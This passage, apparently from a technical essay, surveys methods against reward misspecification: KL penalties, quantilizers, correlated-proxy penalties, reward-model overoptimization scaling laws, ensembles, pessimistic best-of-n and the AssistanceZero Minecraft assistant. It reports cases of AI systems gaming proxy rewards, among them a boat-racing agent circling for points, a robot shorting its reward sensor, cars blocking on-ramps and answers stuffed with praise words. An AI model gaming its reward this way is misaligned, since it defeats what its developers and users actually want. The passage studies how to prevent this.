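KL penalties, like quantilizers, follow from planning against an imaginary opponent. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked this out for KL divergence and a wider family of penalties. Write λ for the number of points that the designers subtract per unit of divergence, and P(a) for the probability that the agent takes action a. Then

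Σ P(a) · U(a) − λ · KL(P, D) = min over Δ of Σ P(a) · [U(a) − Δ(a)],

where Δ(a) is the amount by which the opponent lowers the reward for action a. The opponent has to stay within the budget

Σ D(a) · exp(Δ(a)/λ) ≤ 1.

The left side of the equation is the penalized score that developers train the model to maximize. The right side is the score the model would get if an opponent altered the reward as harmfully as the budget allows. The model therefore gets at least its penalized score under every true reward that the budget covers.

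Making no change already uses the opponent's whole budget, so the opponent can lower the reward for one action only by raising it for another. The most harmful change is Δ(a) = λ · log[P(a)/D(a)], which lowers the reward for actions that training has made likelier and raises it for those it has made rarer. In one example from Brekelmans and colleagues, two actions are worth 1.1 and 0.8, and the base distribution picks each half the time. With λ = 1, the trained agent takes the better action 57% of the time, and the opponent's changes make both worth about 0.96. With λ = 0.1, it takes the better action 95% of the time, and both end up worth about 1.04. After these changes, the agent is indifferent between the two actions in both cases, as the quantilizer was among its top plans. Ortega and Lee had described this indifference for single decisions in 2014.

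Brekelmans and colleagues also trained an agent in a grid world where it earned 5 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 for stepping in water. When the agent was next to the goal, the imaginary opponent lowered the reward for moving towards the goal and raised the reward for moving towards the water. A strong penalty prepared the agent for large changes of this kind but lowered its expected reward, while a weak penalty left it behaving almost like an ordinary maximizer.

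The budget shows which errors a KL penalty protects against. The opponent can lower the reward for an action by at most λ · log(1/D(a)). With λ = 1, that is 6.9 points for an action the base model takes once in a thousand tries, and 20.7 points for one it takes once in a billion. By contrast, with an average error of 1 point, the quantilizer's opponent can lower the reward by 1,000 points for the first action and a billion for the second.

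This explains why KL penalties can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. In the earlier catastrophic Goodhart example, a reward model overrated a one-in-a-billion string by about a million points. To offset an error that large, λ would have to be about 48,000, and a penalty that strong would cancel nearly everything the model being trained could learn from ordinary rewards.

Almost any sensible penalty is the best response to some imaginary opponent, so finding such an opponent doesn't justify the penalty. Designers still have to ask whether the errors the opponent can make resemble their proxy's errors.

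### A KL penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the same penalty without an opponent. They treat the base model as a prior over texts and the reward as evidence. The posterior probability of a text x is then

P*(x) = D(x) · exp(U(x)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A short proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) shows that the penalized score of any model P equals a constant minus λ · KL(P, P*). The score is therefore highest when P matches the posterior exactly.

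A quantilizer also fits this description. It starts with the base distribution and conditions on the plan being in the top fraction q. Korbak and colleagues give the similar example of a chatbot that must never curse. The designers set the probability of every text containing a curse word to zero and leave the relative probabilities of the other texts unchanged.

But the hypotheses in this inference are texts the model might write, not possible accounts of what people want, and the reward counts as evidence about which text to write. Nothing in the formula represents doubt about the reward itself. The designers express how far they trust the reward by choosing λ. At λ = 1, an extra point of reward makes a text about 2.7 times as likely, and at λ = 0.1 it makes the text about 22,000 times as likely. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers limited guidance on how to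 choose settings like λ. They are also trying to solve a different problem, which is that without the penalty the optimal model would produce only the highest-scoring text. They consider this undesirable even if the reward is perfect.

The two derivations give opposite advice once the reward itself is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, worked out what single number should replace an uncertain reward r in each case:

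- Bayesian inference: λ · log E[exp(r/λ)]
- Opponent: −λ · log E[exp(−r/λ)]

If the reward for an answer follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the first formula (the inference version) gives μ + σ²/(2λ) and the second (the opponent version) gives μ − σ²/(2λ). For example, if λ = 2 and the reward has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the inference version gives 6 and the opponent version gives 4. The inference version therefore makes the model favour answers whose reward is uncertain, while the opponent version makes it avoid them.

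An agent that maximized expected reward minus the KL penalty would use 5 and ignore the uncertainty. The inflated figure comes from an extra assumption in the inference version, which treats exp(r/λ) as the probability that an answer is optimal. Averaging that quantity gives heavy weight to the small chance that the answer is superb. The same uncertainty can therefore make an agent bolder, more cautious or neither, depending on the rule its designers choose.

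Hahami and colleagues also show that the opponent's formula connects two familiar rules. It approaches the average reward as λ grows and the opponent weakens, and the lowest reward the agent considers possible as λ shrinks to zero.

### Setting the limit from test data

If the strength of a limit should depend on the proxy's reliability, designers have to measure that reliability. One way is to test the proxy on plans it was not trained on and calculate a generalization bound, which the proxy's average error on new plans from the same source is very unlikely to exceed.

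Suppose no error can be larger than 100 points, and the designers work out the true value of 500 randomly drawn ordinary plans. They find an average error of 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of about 5.5 points for 95% confidence, so they have to assume k is about 6. In the example with 1,000 plans, the best q is then about 35%. To justify a k of 1 and a q of 14%, they would have to test about 60,000 plans. If errors had no maximum size, no number of tests would be enough, because one untested plan could contain an error of any size.

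Designers can also derive a bound from learning theory, without extra tests, but such bounds tend to be loose. For one program that recognizes handwritten digits, the upper bound on the error rate was about 16%, while the actual rate was about 1.8%. If the shop assistant's designers overestimated k by the same factor of nine, they would set q about three times too high.

A more elaborate version replaces the single score with a probability distribution over each plan's true value. The designers test how much probability the distributions give to the true values of ordinary plans. The agent then considers every objective consistent with the test result and sets its probability of choosing each plan to do best in the worst case. The result is often a quantilizer. But if the estimates for the highest-scoring plans are noisy enough, the agent drops those plans and chooses from the ones just below,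 which a quantilizer never does.

Either version needs a base distribution, a way to find the true value of some plans, and test plans drawn from that distribution. The bound doesn't apply directly to plans chosen for their high scores. The factor of 1/q in the quantilizer's guarantee accounts for this selection.

### Stopping before the true reward can fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman et al., 2024) uses geometry to decide when to stop training an agent on a proxy reward. Each way of behaving has an occupancy measure, which is how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Total reward is found by multiplying each of these frequencies by the matching reward and adding the results, so a reward function defines a direction in the space of occupancy measures. The angle between the directions of the proxy and true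 rewards measures how much the two rewards disagree. If the angle is zero, both rank all behaviours the same way.

Training starts by moving roughly straight in the proxy's direction. Eventually it reaches limits on what the agent can do, such as being unable to visit one place more often without visiting another less, and has to turn. After each turn, the same amount of change in behaviour brings a smaller gain in the proxy.

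Suppose the path now makes an angle ψ with the proxy's direction, and the designers know that the true reward's direction lies within an angle θ of the proxy's. In the worst case, the angle between the path and the true reward's direction is ψ + θ, so the true reward could be falling once ψ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. The designers can measure the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour, and they should stop when it falls below sin θ times its highest possible rate. This threshold is half of the highest rate if θ is 30 degrees, and about 17% of it if θ is 10 degrees.

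In tests with small simulated environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. If the designers set θ too high, they only stop sooner than they need to, but setting it too low can be as bad as having no stopping rule.

The rule gives up so much reward because it protects against every possible true reward within the angle. Karwowski and colleagues note that just past the stopping point, one of these rewards starts to fall while most of the others keep rising. If an agent instead averaged over these rewards and considered every direction within the angle equally likely, the average would point exactly along the proxy, so the agent would never stop early.

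### Limits based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) measures a proxy's reliability by its correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy encounters. It defines reward hacking as optimizing a correlated proxy in a way that yields less true reward than the base policy gets. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. But a few self-driving cars can raise the average by blocking the on-ramps, so that motorway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

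They proved that any policy that never does what the base policy never does satisfies

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where both gains are improvements over the base policy, in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of P/D − 1 over what the new policy does, where P and D are the occupancy measures of the new and base policies. It grows much faster than KL divergence when the policy does something the base policy rarely does. The formula suggests a penalty whose strength is proportional to √(1 − r²), which is 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5, 0.44 for 0.9 and 0.14 for 0.99.

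Suppose the shop assistant's scores follow a bell curve and it picks from the top 10% of plans. Its proxy gain is then about 1.75 standard deviations, and χ² is 9. The formula guarantees a true gain of about 0.5 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.9, but guarantees no gain if it is 0.8. If the assistant picks from the top 1% instead, the formula guarantees no gain at a correlation of 0.9, but does guarantee one at 0.99.

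Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in five simulated environments. The table gives the true reward, and higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
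| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In the insulin simulation, the proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy can make every dose slightly smaller than usual, so each action looks normal while the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. This barely raises a penalty on individual actions, but it does raise a penalty on occupancy, which also covers the situations the agent brings about. For a chatbot that gives single answers, the two penalties are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence matters in that row.

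These are strong results, but each figure in the last two columns is for whichever tested penalty strength gave the highest true reward. Designers who can't observe the true reward couldn't choose the penalty strength this way.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) trained agents directly against the worst reward that has correlation r with the proxy. Their agents had better worst-case results than agents trained with the chi-squared penalty. The exact worst case gives a higher guaranteed gain than the formula above, but it guarantees a gain for exactly the same policies.

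Liu and colleagues say that nobody has a principled way to choose r. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. They also found that agents trained with the original chi-squared method sometimes reached situations that the base policy never visits, where the guarantee doesn't apply. Developers have to estimate the divergence with a second neural network, and the original method had trained that network too little. More training greatly reduced the problem.

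Another version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out many implausible opponents. It did best when the features were right and lost its advantage when the true reward included features missing from training.

### Putting the reasons into the prior

These derivations all use a worst case, and Stuart Armstrong doubts that anyone needs one. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, he argues that designers who choose a conservative rule should have a reason to think it will work better. They can then add that reason to the agent's beliefs and let it maximize expected value. This lets the agent weigh the danger against other things that people value, which a worst-case rule can't do.

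He compares maximizing an average with maximizing a minimum over many possible objectives. In one case there are a trillion trillion variables, and people would lose something essential if one particular variable went negative. An agent that maximizes the minimum treats every variable as essential, so it won't take even a tiny risk with any of them. If it maximizes the average instead, it weights the risk to each variable by the chance that the variable is the one that matters.

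Using the minimum can also make an agent reckless. If some essential variable is already negative, the worst case is terrible and nothing else affects it. The agent will then give up almost everything else that people value for a tiny chance of repairing that variable. Armstrong concedes that he put more work into his average than into his minimum, and that a carefully built minimum would look much more like the average. He also acknowledges that people may be so bad at describing all their preferences that a simple conservative rule would be safer in practice.

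The quantilizer both supports his argument and shows a limit to it. Suppose the assistant with 1,000 plans and an average error of 0.5 believes that every plan scoring above 90 is really worth 90. Quantilizing then has as high an expected value as any other option, even with no opponent involved. But under the same belief, running the top-scoring plan every time is just as good, and if the belief is wrong, that plan could have an error of 500 points. The belief can therefore justify quantilizing, but it gives the assistant no reason to prefer quantilizing to a much riskier policy.

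### When there is a real opponent

A reader of Armstrong's post replied with the example of a vehicle that has to get from A to B when every route crosses places where an enemy might have laid mines. The enemy has a limited number of mines, and some may be duds. If the driver can predict where the mines are, or at least assign probabilities to their positions, they can take the route with the lowest expected risk. If they can't predict the enemy, they have to work out the worst possible placement of the mines and choose a random mixture of routes in response. The reader pointed out that this looks a lot like using the minimum.

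Suppose an enemy puts a mine on one of two roads, and there is an even chance that the mine is a dud. A driver who always takes the shorter road faces a 50% risk once the enemy learns this habit. A driver who tosses a coin faces a 25% risk wherever the enemy puts the mine. A Bayesian driver who thinks both roads are equally dangerous has no reason to toss a coin, and may take the shorter road every day.

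Abram Demski makes a similar point in *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?* Adversarial Goodhart, in which other agents learn to exploit a proxy, belongs to game theory, where randomizing is often useful. A shop assistant that always orders from the supplier with the best reviews will soon attract suppliers who fake reviews. If it sometimes orders from others, they gain less by faking them.

Most errors in a proxy don't come from an adversary, though they can look deliberate because an agent's search tends to find the plans that the proxy overrates most. Errors that existed before the search don't change when the agent changes its behavior. If the agent had accurate beliefs about where they were likely to be, it would do at least as well by maximizing expected value as by planning for the worst case. Worst-case planning protects designers who can estimate how large the errors are but not where they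 will be, though the agent gives up reward when the worst case doesn't happen.

### How much optimization does certainty justify?

Demski likes quantilizers partly because greater certainty about the objective lets them optimize harder. This makes him doubt that unlimited optimization becomes safe just because an agent represents its uncertainty. He thinks better knowledge of the objective justifies only a limited amount of additional optimization, unless that knowledge is perfectly accurate. He adds that he may be wrong, and would like to understand why if he is.

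The worst-case derivation mostly supports him. In the example with 1,000 plans, the best q shrinks with the square root of k, so the average error has to fall to a hundredth of its value before the assistant can move from the top 10% to the top 1%. Pure maximizing becomes the best choice once the error is small enough, but only because the list of plans is finite. The top plan scores 0.1 points more than the next one, which justifies always choosing it if the average error is below 0.0001 points. If the assistant compared a million plans spread over the same range of scores, the error would have to be below 0.0000000001 points. A more capable agent therefore needs a much more accurate proxy before it can safely maximize.

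### Pessimism that grows with the number of options

*Approximately Bayesian Reasoning* proposes a compromise without a base distribution or an opponent. An agent with limited computing power can't remove every error from its estimates, so the optimizer's curse remains and gets worse as the agent compares more options. Particle physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect and routinely correct for it.

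The proposal is to estimate the likely error in each option's value, subtract several times that error, and choose the option with the highest remaining value. With 40 options, about one will be overestimated by two standard deviations or more, so the agent subtracts two standard deviations. With 200,000 options, the post recommends subtracting five, although about 4.4 would be enough by the same reasoning if the errors followed a bell curve. Real errors often have heavier tails, which is a reason to subtract more.

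The agent only needs to count options that have a realistic chance of being the best. It can draw error bars around every estimate, count the options whose bars overlap with those of the leading option, work out a smaller multiple for that number, and repeat until the count stops changing. Errors shared by several options also reduce the effective number, since those options are less likely to go wrong independently.

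With 40 contenders, the shop assistant would count a plan with an estimate of 11 and a likely error of 2 as 7, and a plan with an estimate of 120 and a likely error of 100 as −80. It would choose the first plan, as it did when it shrank the estimates towards a prior. If every plan had the same likely error, each would lose the same number of points and the plan with the highest estimate would still win, so the rule would not make the assistant any milder.

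The rule can also be too cautious. Suppose the assistant has already corrected its estimates properly, and the two best of the 40 contenders are estimated at 30 with an error of 20 and 5 with an error of 1. The rule subtracts two errors from each estimate, so the assistant compares −10 with 3 and picks the second plan, which is worth 25 points less on average.

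## How do the two approaches compare when rewards are learned or corrupted?

An early comparison favoured the imposed limit. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studied agents whose reward signal is wrong in some situations. In one example, a house robot finds it can short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower. In another, an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. In both cases the agent sees an observed reward, which is a proxy for the true reward that people care about.

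If the errors can take any form, no agent can do well, because the true rewards could be the exact reverse of the rewards it observes. Everitt and colleagues therefore made the problem much easier by limiting the number of corrupt situations, letting the agent go anywhere and stay there, and assuming that good situations are common.

They then considered two agents. One maximizes the observed reward. The other treats the observed reward only as evidence, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximizes the expected true reward. In the worst case, the second agent does as badly as the first, even though it has the right goal and allows for errors in the observed reward.

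Suppose a robot is in a building with 100 rooms, each with a sensor that measures the room's reward. The sensors read 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and the robot knows that at most two are faulty. It visits every room and settles in the one it thinks is best, say the room that reads 1. But that room may really be worth 0.01, and the room that reads 0.01 may really be worth 1. The readings would be the same if every sensor worked, so the robot stays in the worst room forever. It considered this possibility from the start, but nothing it could observe would have revealed the error.

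A quantilizer does better here. It picks at random among the 15 rooms with readings of at least 0.86 and earns an average of about 0.86 a turn. Its average is at least 0.74 no matter which two sensors are faulty.

This is a worst-case result, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that randomizing would achieve nothing if faults occurred at random. The top room would then be faulty only 2% of the time. If a faulty reading carried no information, a robot that went there would earn about 0.99 on average, compared with about 0.92 for the quantilizer. They reply that in the shower and the boat race, the errors were exactly where optimization led the agent.

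They also ran an experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the rest had a true reward of 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard method that maximizes observed reward, and softmax is a version that chooses more randomly. The three quantilizers differ in the lowest observed reward they accept.

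| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, 0.2 | Quantilizer, 0.5 | Quantilizer, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

With four goal tiles and one corrupt tile, a quantilizer that picks evenly among the five should average 0.72, and the observed average was close to that. With one goal tile it should average 0.45, but two of the three quantilizers fell far short. Results also varied greatly between runs, because a quantilizer that picks the corrupt tile stays there. The softmax results show that randomness alone isn't enough. Everitt and colleagues did not run the Bayesian agent in this experiment, so their only comparison of it with the quantilizer is in their theorems.

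### What richer feedback adds

The Bayesian agent recovers if it can check rewards from elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues proved this for an agent that can learn about each situation either from a place known to be safe or from more than twice as many places as could be corrupt. With two faulty sensors, five viewpoints on each room are enough, because at least three of them must show the true reward. The agent then learns all the true rewards, and its average loss per turn shrinks to zero. The quantilizer's guarantee still allows a loss of up to 0.26 a turn, however long it runs.

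Careful human evaluations in a laboratory could provide such checks, and so could stories, which describe many situations other than the agent's current one. Assistance games are a borderline case, since the agent learns mostly from what the human does in the current situation. If the shop assistant's microphone turns every "stop" into "carry on" in the stockroom, and the owner discusses the stockroom only while standing in it, the assistant will conclude that the owner approves of its work there. A written note about the stockroom, read in another room, would reveal the mistake.

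### How a learned reward goes wrong

To train the reward model used in RLHF, developers show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then adjust the score r that the model gives each answer, so that the formula

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

fits the recorded choices as well as possible. A lead of 1 point means that people should prefer A about 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 points about 95%. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both tend to find high-scoring answers unlike the ones people compared, where nothing has tested the scores.

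Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens next. Human judgments are expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from most of those labels. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters was then optimized against each proxy. The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score R followed

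- best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using up to 1,000 samples per question, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

The formulas imply that over-optimization has to go quite far before it cancels the whole gain. With best-of-n, the gold score returns to its starting point at four times the divergence at which it peaks. If the peak came at 19 samples, some gain would remain until about 8,100 samples. With reinforcement learning, the score returns to its starting point at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

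Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at any given divergence but made no measurable difference to the gold score. It also made training settle at a smaller divergence, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. In this experiment, the penalty could keep the model from moving past the divergence where the gold score peaked, but it could not raise that peak. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

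Better proxies, whether from larger reward models or more data, raised the peak, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit formula for the effect of data. A larger language model (6 billion parameters) peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller one.

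The fall also shows that the errors were not just normally distributed noise independent of the true value, so shrinking every score by the same fraction would not have been enough.

Developers don't avoid the problem by dropping the reward model. Direct alignment methods train a language model on people's choices without one, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar decline with these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted this decline well.

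### Asking several reward models

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five models and tried three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose five reward models score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all five score a second answer 2.5. The first answer wins on average score, 3 to 2.5. The second wins if we compare the lowest scores, 2.5 to 2, or subtract half the variance from each average, 2.5 to 1. Averaging alone just produces another fixed reward model, as it did for agents with several possible objectives, so the caution comes from using the lowest score or subtracting the variance.

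Coste and colleagues used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a gold model with 7 billion. In some tests they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, because human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time. With best-of-n and 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% without the added errors and by up to about 75% with them. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimization even at 12,500 samples, while averaging over-optimized when labels were wrong.

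In reinforcement learning, the cautious ensembles reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it without a KL penalty. Adding a penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, twenty times as strong, and performed significantly worse as a result. Good uncertainty estimates therefore allowed a much looser limit, but some limit was still necessary.

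Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They used real human judgments for two of their three tasks and trained each language model roughly to convergence. Developers usually build a reward model by pretraining a language model on a large body of text, then fine-tuning it on people's choices. The team repeated both stages with different random seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

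These models were about equally accurate on ordinary answers but disagreed once optimization began. On summaries and on helpful dialogue, two models with different pretraining picked different winners from 16 answers more than half the time. In one summarization test with the largest reward models, a still larger evaluator preferred the selected summary to one from the original model

- 85.3% of the time with a single reward model,
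- 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and
- 90% with an ensemble whose members did not.

Even the most varied ensembles shared errors. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were in list format, compared with about 8% of the answers people had judged. Summaries doubled in length after training for quality, and became short and left out numbers after training for factual accuracy. All five ensemble members gave these changes high scores, so comparing their scores did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near cases that are hard to decide, but often underestimate it far from their training data, where every member can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. An agent that is uncertain about its objective has the same problem if all its hypotheses omit the same feature.

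Ensembles that save compute by sharing nearly everything except a final layer are a little suspect, because their members probably share most of their mistakes too. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one 1.3-billion-parameter model three separate output layers, and the model reached about the same gold score as three full reward models. But an overview in *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with separate small adjustments inside the network resisted reward hacking better than ensembles with separate output layers.

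### Bayesian reward models

A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. Ordinary training keeps only the weights that fit the data best. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) added a small set of weights and fitted a bell curve around their best-fitting values. Each answer then gets an average score and a variance, which tends to be larger for answers unlike the training data. They subtracted a multiple of the variance or standard deviation from the average score.

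The proxy reward model had 70 million parameters, the language model 1.4 billion and the gold model 7 billion. One over-optimized answer, to a question about companies that give back to the community, repeated "quality" and "integrity" over and over. It scored 7.1 on the proxy and −0.9 on the gold model. With best-of-n, the gold score of an ordinary reward model fell when the number of samples was large, and the uncertainty penalty considerably reduced this drop. Combining the penalty with an ensemble improved on the ensemble alone. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the Bayesian method had the highest gold score, but this result leaves open how it would compare with a well-chosen KL penalty.

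*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that infers a probability distribution over rewards from a few examples supplied when someone uses it.

### Pessimistic selection in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has returned to best-of-n, where the same setting controls how widely the model searches and how much it can exploit errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate the two. Their method multiplies the original model's probability for each answer by

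max(0, (U − c) / β),

where U is the answer's proxy score, β is a strength set by the designers, and c is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A quantilizer raises all the answers above its cutoff by the same factor, whereas this rule raises the better ones more. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the cutoff is about 0.55 and the best answer becomes about 4.5 times likelier. Drawing more samples doesn't change that figure. With ordinary best-of-n, 512 samples could make a rare answer almost 512 times likelier.

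Huang and colleagues proved that this rule maximizes the proxy score minus a chi-squared penalty, the kind that did well in the tests with correlated proxies. They also bounded how much worse each method can do than a better policy that stays reasonably close to the original model. If ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers, then, ignoring logarithms, best-of-n with the ideal n can lose an amount proportional to ε to the power 2/3, while the new method loses at most an amount proportional to ε. If the reward model became 1,000 times more accurate, the first bound would shrink by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 1,000. No method can improve on the second bound by more than a constant factor.

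The method is an imposed limit, although it is called pessimism. The best β depends on the reward model's average error, and the method does not estimate the error for any particular answer. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, while accuracy under the new method did not fall.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) say in *From Curiosity to Caution* that Huang and colleagues' method struggles to beat best-of-n when best-of-n already uses the right n. They think the method is too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike. Their method, which they call caution, estimates uncertainty separately for each answer. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal activity. The network predicts badly when an answer is unfamiliar, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from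 the answer's score.

They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and up to 512 sampled answers per question. The small network learned only from answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 has harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard tests other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best number of samples and then at 512.

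| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and reduced it on the other two tests. But on both harder tests, Yu and colleagues got the best results by ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer. That is closer to imitating a base distribution than to reasoning about what people want. The penalty measures how unusual an answer is, so it would also count against a brilliant but unfamiliar answer.

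Some of the gain from caution may come from favoring answers in the required format. In one example, the reward model's first choice among 1,000 answers was wrong and also ignored the required format. With caution, it dropped to 996th place. A larger network matched the reward model's activity much better on average, but accuracy at 512 samples was 80.2%, compared with 82.2% for a simpler network. The larger network also predicted the activity well for unfamiliar answers, so its prediction errors no longer identified them as unfamiliar.

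The table compares caution with an unrestricted reward model, not with Huang and colleagues' limit. Yu and colleagues base their case against that limit on argument and the earlier published results.

### An assistance game in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only tiny assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. In it, a person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, and an AI assistant helps without being told what the house should look like. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect change.

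An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, could build a house when it knew the design but barely helped when it didn't. Early in training most of its changes were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. It held back because it had failed to learn, though an observer might mistake this for caution. When Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded it only for its own changes, it became slightly more helpful. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

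AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. A neural network estimates which type of block the person wants at each location and what the person will do next. During training, a search program uses these estimates to plan. The assistant practised with a simulated person based partly on recordings of five people building houses. The table compares it with an assistant trained to predict human builders (pretraining) and with one trained further to imitate an expert helper (fine-tuning). All three worked with a simulated person on houses they had not seen.

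| Assistant | Share of house completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretraining | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with human players, each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone or with different helpers. On average, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others that were wrong in the same way.

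These results counter the objection that assistance games are too hard to solve beyond toy examples, but they provide much less evidence about safety. The main measures were progress on the house, the number of actions and helpfulness, none of which shows whether the assistant holds back from a risky action or accepts being switched off. Mistakes were also easy to undo, since a misplaced block can be removed. The assistant could represent any arrangement of the available blocks, so the true goal was always among its hypotheses, and the experiment didn't test what happens when the hypotheses leave out something people want.

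Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF. In RLHF, people usually judge one response at a time, and it is hard to say whether a single action, such as a step to the left, was helpful. For future work, they propose training language models through assistance games in which a simulated user has a hidden task, so that the model has a reason to ask questions.

### Current practice and missing comparisons

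Imposed limits are common in language model training. The textbook on RLHF describes KL penalties as part of most implementations as of 2026, and Huang and colleagues say that developers widely use best-of-n and similar methods when training leading models. Neither source gives the strength of the limit that any particular company applies to its newest model. The evidence for uncertainty estimates comes from research experiments, mostly with models of 3 billion parameters or fewer, and doesn't show whether any leading developer relies on them.

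None of these experiments compares a quantilizer with an agent that learns the true objective from a person when both are given the same flawed proxy, although that comparison would matter most. Carey compared quantilizers with maximizers and imitators, the Lavaland tests compared inverse reward design with following the written reward literally, and the tests with correlated proxies compared one penalty with another. Coste and colleagues came closest by comparing ensembles with a KL penalty. But when an ensemble's members disagree, their method lowers the answer's score without asking a person which member is right, whereas deference is worthwhile in the off-switch game because the agent can ask.

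Researchers could run the missing test in the Minecraft game by leaving one type of block out of the assistant's possible goals, making some of its mistakes permanent, and comparing the assistant with a quantilizer based on recordings of human players.
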